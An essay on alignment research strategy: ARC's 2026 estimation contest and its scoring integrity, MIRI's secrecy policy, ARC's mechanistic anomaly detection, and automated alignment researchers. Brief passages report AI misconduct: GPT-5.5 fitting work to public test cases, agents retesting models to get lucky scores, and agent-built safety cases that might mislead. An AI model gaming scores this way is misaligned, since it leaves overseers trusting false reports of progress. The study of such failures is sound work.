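According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the first phase opened on 18 June. In both phases, four-fifths of the prize money was for the three best scores, and the rest was for the best algorithmic contribution, chosen at ARC's discretion.

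### Sampling led the first phase

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. ARC had "strongly" expected the best algorithms for the contest to avoid sampling entirely, and had already beaten sampling on wide networks with few layers. In the warm-up, the leading entries appeared to be variants of ARC's own method. Phase 1 used networks four times as deep, where that method was weak and had the most room to improve.

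The better sampling entries chose their inputs carefully. Doubling the input to one of these networks exactly doubles the output, so the effect of an input's length is easy to calculate and only its direction needs sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of 66,048 directions, made up of 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions and the opposite of each. Directions from different groups are always about 86° or 94° apart, so the set covers the space very evenly. The entry scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, 4.2 times better than the organizers' reference score for plain sampling.

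Participants who tried both approaches did much better with sampling. One team reports in *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* that its mechanistic entry scored 17.7 × 10⁻⁷ and its sampling entry 3.07 × 10⁻⁷. Another participant admits in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* to spending most of the effort on "the wrong branch", partly because of a misread table that seemed to show the mechanistic method winning.

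*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes two entries, a mechanistic one for the contribution prize and another in case it could win on score. The mechanistic entry scored about 16.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the other did better at 0.91 × 10⁻⁷. The better entry was also partly mechanistic. It sampled well-spread directions, then corrected the result using a calculation of what should happen in the first few layers. This correction reduced the error by 17.6%.

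*A technique census of Phase 1*, which the participant jamesrahenry compiled from public write-ups in August, gives a reason for the mechanistic entries' poor results. When a simple mechanistic method gets a layer's average slightly wrong, the error passes through the following layers without shrinking or growing. Each of those layers adds its own error, and the total is large after 32 layers.

### A different shape for the second phase

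AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) reports that in July ARC still expected cumulant propagation to beat carefully chosen samples in the long run, and considered new sampling methods less interesting as research. For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, which AIcrowd said was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

*Everything we tried* reports that 504aldo, a one-person team, was in about tenth place in September with a version of cumulant propagation that scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. By 504aldo's measurements, pure sampling would have scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on the new networks, more than 200 times worse. The leaders had not published their methods, so it is not known whether they also used cumulant propagation.

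The change in shape probably explains most of this reversal. jamesrahenry's update of *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026) describes an experiment that compared a simple mechanistic method with plain sampling on networks of many sizes. Sampling caught up with the mechanistic method before 24 layers in networks with 64 neurons per layer, but only at 48 layers or more in networks with 1,024. On the Phase 1 networks the two methods were about equal, so a modest improvement in sampling was enough to put it ahead.

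Neither phase therefore settles which approach is better in general. The organizers chose the second shape after seeing the results from the first, so a mechanistic winner in Phase 2 would be weak evidence for ARC's original expectation. The experiment across many sizes, which a participant ran without being scored on it, is more informative than either leaderboard.

### Keeping the score honest

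ARC had warned at the start that entrants could cheat the software that counted their operations. In Phase 1, entrants could also compute outside this software, and AIcrowd counted the time this took against them. In Phase 2, it banned such computation. An entry's Python code could still decide which counted operation to run next, but had at most 0.4 seconds per network. Automated checks examined every submission, and a person reviewed any cases the checks could not resolve.

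Some participants helped police the contest. One, mliston, disclosed that the software sometimes counted multiplications but not additions, which roughly halved the measured computation. The bug had produced mliston's best public score, and mliston did not put that entry forward for the final ranking. Another participant recorded that an audit by a second AI model found that GPT-5.5 had fitted its work to the public test cases.

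The two best scores of Phase 1, 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, were removed from the public leaderboard in August. The best remaining score after the organizers' final rescore was 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. The removed entries' errors were so small that they approached the error in the organizers' own answer key, and no published method could account for them.

An entry can also do well by fitting the particular networks on the public leaderboard. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. AIcrowd replied that it would re-run selected entries on newly generated networks and award prizes only on those results.

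Those results do not seem to be public. Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and a participant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that the winners were due on 15 November. AIcrowd and ARC had also planned a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference for 11–12 December, although AIcrowd had marked the date as unconfirmed. By early December, neither appeared to have published winners for either phase, so all the scores given here are provisional. Some may fall when AIcrowd runs the entries on new networks.

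### Who shared ideas and who kept quiet

Most of the entrants with good scores published nothing. The August census mentions a participant who scanned 1,405 scored submissions and found 864 that scored higher than the participant's own, nearly all of them undocumented. The census attributes this to incentives: "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". A team near the top had a lot to lose if a rival copied its method before the deadline, while a lower-ranked team could still win a contribution prize, or a smaller award for helping the community, with a good write-up.

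The write-ups that did appear were useful to other teams. Team SOX had published a way of sorting neurons into those that are almost always off, almost always on, or could be either. A neuron that is always off contributes nothing, and one that is always on passes its total along unchanged, so the program can use its computation on the rest. Another participant, pranay212, combined this method with evenly spread directions and scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ for Team SOX.

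Two participants also proved theorems about the well-spread directions. According to jamesrahenry, kaileh57 showed that no other fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights could reduce a standard theoretical measure of error by more than 0.0233%. Within a day, ely2sh posted a proof that sets built from groups of perpendicular directions work best when the angles between groups are equal. Both theorems treat the network as infinitely wide, so they are only a guide to real networks. Even so, other entrants could conclude from them that they had little to gain by looking for a better fixed set.

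The leading entry after the August rescore had an error about a fifth of what those directions usually gave. If the score is genuine, the entry's author, ednacob, must have found a method the theorems don't cover, perhaps one that adapts to each network. This method may be the most valuable idea of Phase 1, but ednacob had not published it.

In Phase 2, 504aldo released a complete method before the deadline, along with a list of 25 ideas that had failed. The team said it did not expect to catch the leaders, so it had little to lose. One forum user soon counted 13 exact copies under other people's accounts. Others improved the code, and 504aldo saw from the leaderboard that someone had cut its compute by 7–22% without losing accuracy, but could not tell how. As in the TopCoder experiment, visible code spread quickly and people built on it, but in this contest those who improved it did not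 have to share their changes.

Entrants' use of AI models makes it harder to count the contest's independent attempts. An AI wrote every line of 504aldo's code, and *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. At least four teams separately built the complete set of 66,048 directions. One participant, andrei_bulzan, suggested that entrants may have arrived at similar constructions because they consulted similar models.

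### What ARC wanted and what the score measured

The contest scored progress toward a conceptual aim, understanding networks through their weights, with a number that more than a hundred teams could try to lower. By 10 September the Phase 2 leaderboard had 139 entries. The ELK prize drew a field at least as large, but a team in Phase 1 of this contest could test up to 50 versions of its entry a day without waiting for a researcher to read them.

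Many of the improvements were of a kind ARC did not want. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC says it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or careful performance optimization, all of which can improve a score. Even 504aldo's mechanistic entry roughly halved its score over its last seven listed versions by using less compute, with no gain in accuracy. ARC meant the contribution prize to correct for this, but the prize relied on the expert judgement that a score was supposed to replace, and it carried only a fifth of the money.

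There is still a good case that ARC learned something worth paying for. It had said it ultimately wanted the best-performing algorithm of any kind, and it had made a confident prediction. Outsiders showed where that prediction looked doubtful and how the answer depends on width and depth. They also raised the standard for mechanistic methods, since sampling with well-chosen inputs is much harder to beat than sampling with random ones. A small group committed to one approach might not have put as much work into its rival.

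This knowledge is less relevant to the safety question behind the contest. If a network does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a sample of 66,048 random inputs has only about a 0.007% chance of including such an input. Missing it would barely change the estimate of the average output, so an entrant could score very well with a method that is useless for finding rare behaviour.

A contest could score estimates of rare behaviour directly, but the organizers would need to know the correct answers. Two participants inferred that the answers for this contest came from running each network on about a billion random inputs, which would contain the dangerous case only once on average. The organizers might therefore have to plant the rare behaviour themselves, much as experimenters now train models to hide facts that the experimenters already know.

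## Small research groups in alignment theory, open and closed

Two small non-profits have worked on alignment theory for years and made opposite choices about openness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided in 2018 to keep most of its research private. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the ELK problem, publishes its plans, its results and some of its failures.

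### MIRI before and after 2018

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it focused on the theory of reasoning and agency and published much of this work.

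One of its best-known results, *logical induction* (2016), concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Before anyone calculates a distant digit of pi, a 10% chance that it is 7 seems sensible, but standard probability theory allows only 0% or 100%, because logic already fixes the digit. A logical inductor treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. It sets them so that no trader who uses an efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the prices repeatedly failed to reflect a pattern that such a program could detect, a trader could use the pattern to make such profits.

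The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and MIRI did not expect engineers to use it. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, valued such results for "deconfusion", by which he meant enabling people to think about a subject without talking nonsense. He said that before logical induction, nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts.

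In 2017 MIRI began a different programme, in which its researchers wrote software, much of it in Haskell, and looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train nearly all modern AI systems. They wanted systems whose reasoning people could follow from the start. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most results would stay inside the organization unless staff explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme response it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous research.

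### The argument for secrecy

MIRI's most distinctive premise was that its results might help people build dangerous AI. It compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so users know how large the rounding error could be. This makes calculations safer but not faster. Researchers relied on probability theory to develop machine learning systems that can recognize a cat in a photograph, which the theory alone cannot do. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own results would resemble, so it preferred to wait before publishing them, possibly for a very long time.

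This premise is too broad. Almost any basic insight into reasoning might have an unforeseen use, and a group that cannot tell harmful results from harmless ones will withhold both. Others may also find a withheld result independently, as public cryptographers did with GCHQ's. MIRI acknowledged this, and also that the danger would be smaller if existing methods were already close to producing powerful AI, because a new theory would then have little time to affect the outcome. Events since 2018 look more like this case, because the leading systems still depend on gradient descent. But MIRI's staff disagreed at the time about how soon powerful AI would arrive, and they did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

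MIRI's next premise was that openness inhibits thought. Its researchers reported that they shied away from ideas whose risks they had not yet considered. They said they thought more freely and had wider-ranging discussions in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. They also spent less effort imagining how outsiders would judge their work. Wiles gave a similar reason for hiding his work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

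These reports are evidence of how the researchers felt, but MIRI did not publish a comparison of what they produced in open and closed settings. People may also feel freer in private because nobody is criticizing them. In the TopCoder experiment, the best algorithm from the group that kept its code private was worse than the best from the group that shared. Even if privacy helps at an early stage, that is a stronger case for waiting some months to share work than for keeping it private indefinitely.

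MIRI's remaining premise was that explaining unfinished ideas takes time and helps few people. Soares compared MIRI's work at the time, at best, to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood much about electromagnetism but could not express it mathematically. Most scientists, he argued, could have ignored the notebooks and waited for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose, so he doubted that outsiders were losing much.

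The comparison better supports openness. By MIRI's account, Maxwell found the mathematical language by reading Faraday's work, which he could not have done if Faraday had kept it secret. Soares also said that writing the logical induction paper had made its authors less confused. The time they spent explaining their idea was therefore partly research time.

MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. It also regretted that outsiders working on the same problems would find it harder to collaborate. These drawbacks had kept it from adopting secrecy in earlier years, but by 2018 it had more money, cared less about outreach, and expected secrecy to make research significantly faster overall.

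### What outsiders can infer from silence

The project moved too slowly. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some of his colleagues still hoped to rescue the project.

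Outsiders are less able to choose between these explanations. They know that people with full access to the work, and strong reasons to want it to succeed, gave up on it after about four years. This is good evidence that the programme had not produced anything its leaders considered close to a solution. It does not show that secrecy caused the failure, since many open projects have failed too. Other researchers also cannot learn from it which ideas to avoid. By contrast, when the contest entrant 504aldo published 25 ideas that had not worked, other teams could skip them.

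While a programme is still running, a policy of secrecy makes its silence hard to interpret, which protects a productive group from unfair suspicion but protects an unproductive one equally. Suppose a donor gives a research group a 50% chance of being productive, and an unproductive group never publishes anything. If a productive group that publishes by default has a 10% chance of releasing nothing for two years, two years of silence should lower the donor's estimate to about 9%. If a productive group that withholds by default has a 90% chance of releasing nothing over the same period, the silence should lower the estimate only to about 47%.

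A donor can ask a trusted expert to look at the private work, but everyone else must then trust the expert. *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy* describes an attempt to find out why Open Philanthropy, one of MIRI's largest funders, had given MIRI a grant. Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on an expert reviewer and did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning.

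MIRI has since made public communication and policy change its top priority because it doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. It continued to support some technical work.

At MIRI, Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the change in a dissenting note to the strategy update, arguing that research was the organization's greater advantage in the medium to long term. A reader of the update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. If so, their failures count as only a few independent attempts and are weak evidence about whether someone with different assumptions would succeed. This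 is a reasonable objection to despair about theory, but it does not answer MIRI's point about time, since a person who starts from different assumptions may need years to develop them.

### From eliciting knowledge to explaining behaviour

After the ELK report, ARC's researchers looked for a way to distinguish the reasons behind a model's output. In the report's SmartVault example, a forecast may show the diamond because the diamond is there or because a photograph covers the lens. A program that detected a change in the reason could raise an alarm even though no person could label the case correctly. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

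It requires a precise account of what counts as a reason. In 2022 Christiano and two colleagues proposed *heuristic arguments*, which treat quantities as independent until somebody finds a connection between them. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a detector classifies an AI system's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the system shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about three million random inputs in total, while observing all three together would take about 10¹⁸.

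In 2025 ARC reorganized its research around a more concrete aim, the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, the principle is that for every computation with random inputs, some mechanistic method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling for the same amount of work. The method may use an explanation about as long as the computation's description.

ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The revised version requires one explanation to help with a randomly chosen question from a large family, so the explanation has to describe how the computation works.

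The word "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. ARC illustrates it with a computation that outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs someone tries. Sampling suggests that the average output is 1. If a mechanistic method gave an expected average of 0 and did not explain the ones, it would adjust its estimate only for the hundred inputs checked. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) gives the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

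ARC says its researchers' opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide their work. Small groups have an advantage here because a few colleagues who talk every day can apply a standard they cannot yet write down. A contest with a hundred teams needs a score, and ARC's 2026 contest attracted many methods that scored well but were not mechanistic.

### What ARC showed about random networks

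ARC's clearest success so far is its May 2026 paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Running a network with *n* neurons in each layer once takes work proportional to *n*². Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε, so its total work is proportional to *n*²/ε². ARC's researchers proved that their method needs work proportional to only *n*/ε². The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers, requires ε to be small enough, and assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial. The experiments instead used the standard rule of replacing negative numbers with zero.

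In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version began to do worse than sampling. The proof does not cover networks that grow deeper as well as wider.

The 2026 contest scored only estimates of average outputs, but the paper also tested estimates of rare events, which are much closer to the safety problem. ARC's researchers changed the networks to output whether a certain value exceeded 3, and looked at networks in which this seldom happened. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, their method could estimate a probability of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. A sample of 5,695 runs has only about a 1% chance of including such an event.

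However, all of this depends on the weights being random, and training adds structure that the method does not track. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing step is a way to update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. In a small test, ARC used its estimates to train one network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

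### A ten per cent chance

In August 2026 Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as a backup in case they do. The work depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a neural network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds.

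Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models, including those trained on real-world data, automatically and efficiently, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. He expects the next few years of ARC's work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

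These figures are Christiano's own judgement, and he published them while recruiting staff. They are still useful to outsiders because he has said in advance which bet he expects to lose if the plan fails. He also thinks there is a significant chance that ARC would discover such a failure within 6 to 12 months. By contrast, MIRI's leaders could not say which part of their plan had failed even after they had abandoned it.

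### A person-year on a false conjecture

On 4 December 2026, ARC reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) that its researchers and visitors had spent about a person-year on a conjecture that now appears to be false.

With this conjecture, ARC tried to avoid defining "mechanistic". With *N* random samples, the expected squared error of an estimate is proportional to 1/*N*. The sum of these errors over all sample sizes is proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on, which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic method whose errors add up to a finite total. Such a method would have to beat sampling, but perhaps only slightly. For example, its errors might fall like 1/(*N* × (log *N*)²), which is just fast enough to keep the total finite.

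A finite total is a purely formal property, unlike "mechanistic". If the conjecture had been true, ARC could have asked AI systems to search for methods with this property, hoping that these methods would also be mechanistic. The plan resembled replacing "knows" in ELK with a definition that a computer could check.

The researchers found methods with a finite total for several problems, including estimating what fraction of possible answers satisfy a random set of logical constraints. After about six months, just as they were about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim during a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC. ARC verified it in Lean. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how often a method looks up information about the computation. Disproving the main version, which counts all computation, may also require assuming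 that certain problems are hard. Hilton and colleagues call the main version "very likely false".

The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires a method to match sampling. The plan was also weak because sampling with carefully spread inputs often achieves a finite total without being mechanistic. A search for this property could therefore have found the wrong kind of method even if the conjecture had been true.

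Hilton and colleagues call the effort a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the start. They think they should have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. They have since put more work into concepts, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for still more capable systems. They published their original paper roughly as planned, adding a short AI-generated summary of the counterexample rather than writing a full explanation. GPT-6 Astra, a public model, can reconstruct a counterexample from the summary, but this does not show that it could have found one without help.

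Their verdict seems right about the proofs but less clearly so about the whole person-year. Somebody had to invent the conjecture before a model could refute it, and the work produced methods that ARC can still use. The more avoidable loss may have been the delay in asking for help. ARC seems to have shared the conjecture mainly with visitors and collaborators before December. The conjecture was well suited to a public challenge because it was precise and a program could check a counterexample. If ARC had posted it in the summer, outsiders with their own AI tools could have started looking for a counterexample while ARC worked on other things. But public models were weaker then, and the outsiders might have found nothing.

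The case also shows how a small open group can come to depend on a closed one. ARC had access to the model that found the counterexample only because OpenAI agreed to collaborate. Christiano plans to hire someone to automate ARC's research, whose job will include securing access to models and computing power.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

AI systems can already do some alignment research with little guidance when a test measures progress. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The goal was to match the performance the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that nine agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and this target in 800 hours of combined work, for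 about $18,000.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner then applied the approach to ten alignment failures. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, reading each other's results on a shared forum. The 28 human researchers in the comparison group had up to eight hours and contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. On deception, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

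Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The agents could test a method, see its score and improve it, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their results.

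When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' forum in a test on one failure, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence that sharing helped. On the same failure, 98% of the agents' proposals used one basic training method. This did not obviously hurt their results, since runs with a wider variety of ideas did no better.

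About 2.4% of the 1,601 proposals involved cheating. In most of these cases, an agent retested the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Human entrants in prize contests can exploit noise in the same way.

These results do not carry over to problems without a score. Chen and colleagues cite ELK as a task too hard to supervise in this way, and models have done little better than chance at choosing between research proposals. Even a task with a score can go wrong if the score doesn't capture the task's purpose. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three sets of runs at the organization Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often came away with mistaken impressions. Agents also misunderstood the aims behind the scores they were raising.

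*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a more serious version of this problem, in which developers might rely on AI agents to build the case that each new generation of agents is safe, and then hand over more of the research. The paper argues that such a case could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent deliberately sabotaged it. A model's proof in Lean avoids this danger if the theorem is stated correctly, because Lean checks the proof. ARC could therefore rely on the counterexample without fully understanding it. An AI system's argument that a new definition captures what a model "knows" would have no such check.

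### Recruiting mathematicians

Some people in alignment have proposed paying leading mathematicians to work on the problem. The simple model of ability and numbers gives this some support for very hard problems. Yudkowsky argued against the proposal in 2022 because he thought that people with famous achievements in other fields had often relied on quick, clear feedback about which results were good, and might not do as well without it.

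Nobody has tested the proposal by hiring a group of such people and comparing their work with that of existing alignment researchers. MIRI's experience suggests that general ability is not enough for conceptual work. Before 2017, it could speed up its research only with what Soares called a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, and it required new staff to share its sense of which questions were worth asking. That requirement may have been sensible, but it also tends to exclude people who would approach the problem differently.

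It may be easier to give mathematicians a problem than to hire them. Winer describes the search for new estimation methods as "extremely parallelizable". One academic could study transformers, the networks behind language models, while another worked on Turing machines and a third on a system from physics. None would need to join ARC or accept its whole view of AI risk. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson has already co-written a paper related to one of ARC's conjectures.

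The case for recruiting mathematicians to prove theorems has weakened since the autumn of 2026 because AI now does more of this work. AI models produced ARC's counterexample and proofs of several famous conjectures. A mathematician might now contribute more by noticing that a definition is wrong or that a question has a better formulation. A record of difficult proofs is only indirect evidence of that skill, and a recruiter could learn more by asking candidates to criticize a few alignment proposals.

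### Funding many teams

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds many separate teams instead of gathering people in one organization. In principle, this gives each team the freedom of a small group and lets the field pursue several approaches at once, as Kitcher recommended. The teams can also share results by publishing them, without having to agree on a single plan.

One substantial result so far is ARC's paper on wide random networks, which acknowledges funding from the project. But ARC had chosen this line of research in 2025, so the money may have sped up the work without changing its direction. One paper from an established group also gives little evidence of how well the project finds new people or unfamiliar ideas.

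If 20 teams all assume that people can recognize a model's bad behaviour once someone points it out, all 20 approaches will fail on a model whose bad behaviour people can't recognize even then. The institute could ask each team to name the assumption most likely to make its approach fail, and count the different answers. It could also require a short public account of each failed project, so that other teams know which ideas have failed and why. Nobody outside MIRI could learn this from its 2017 programme.
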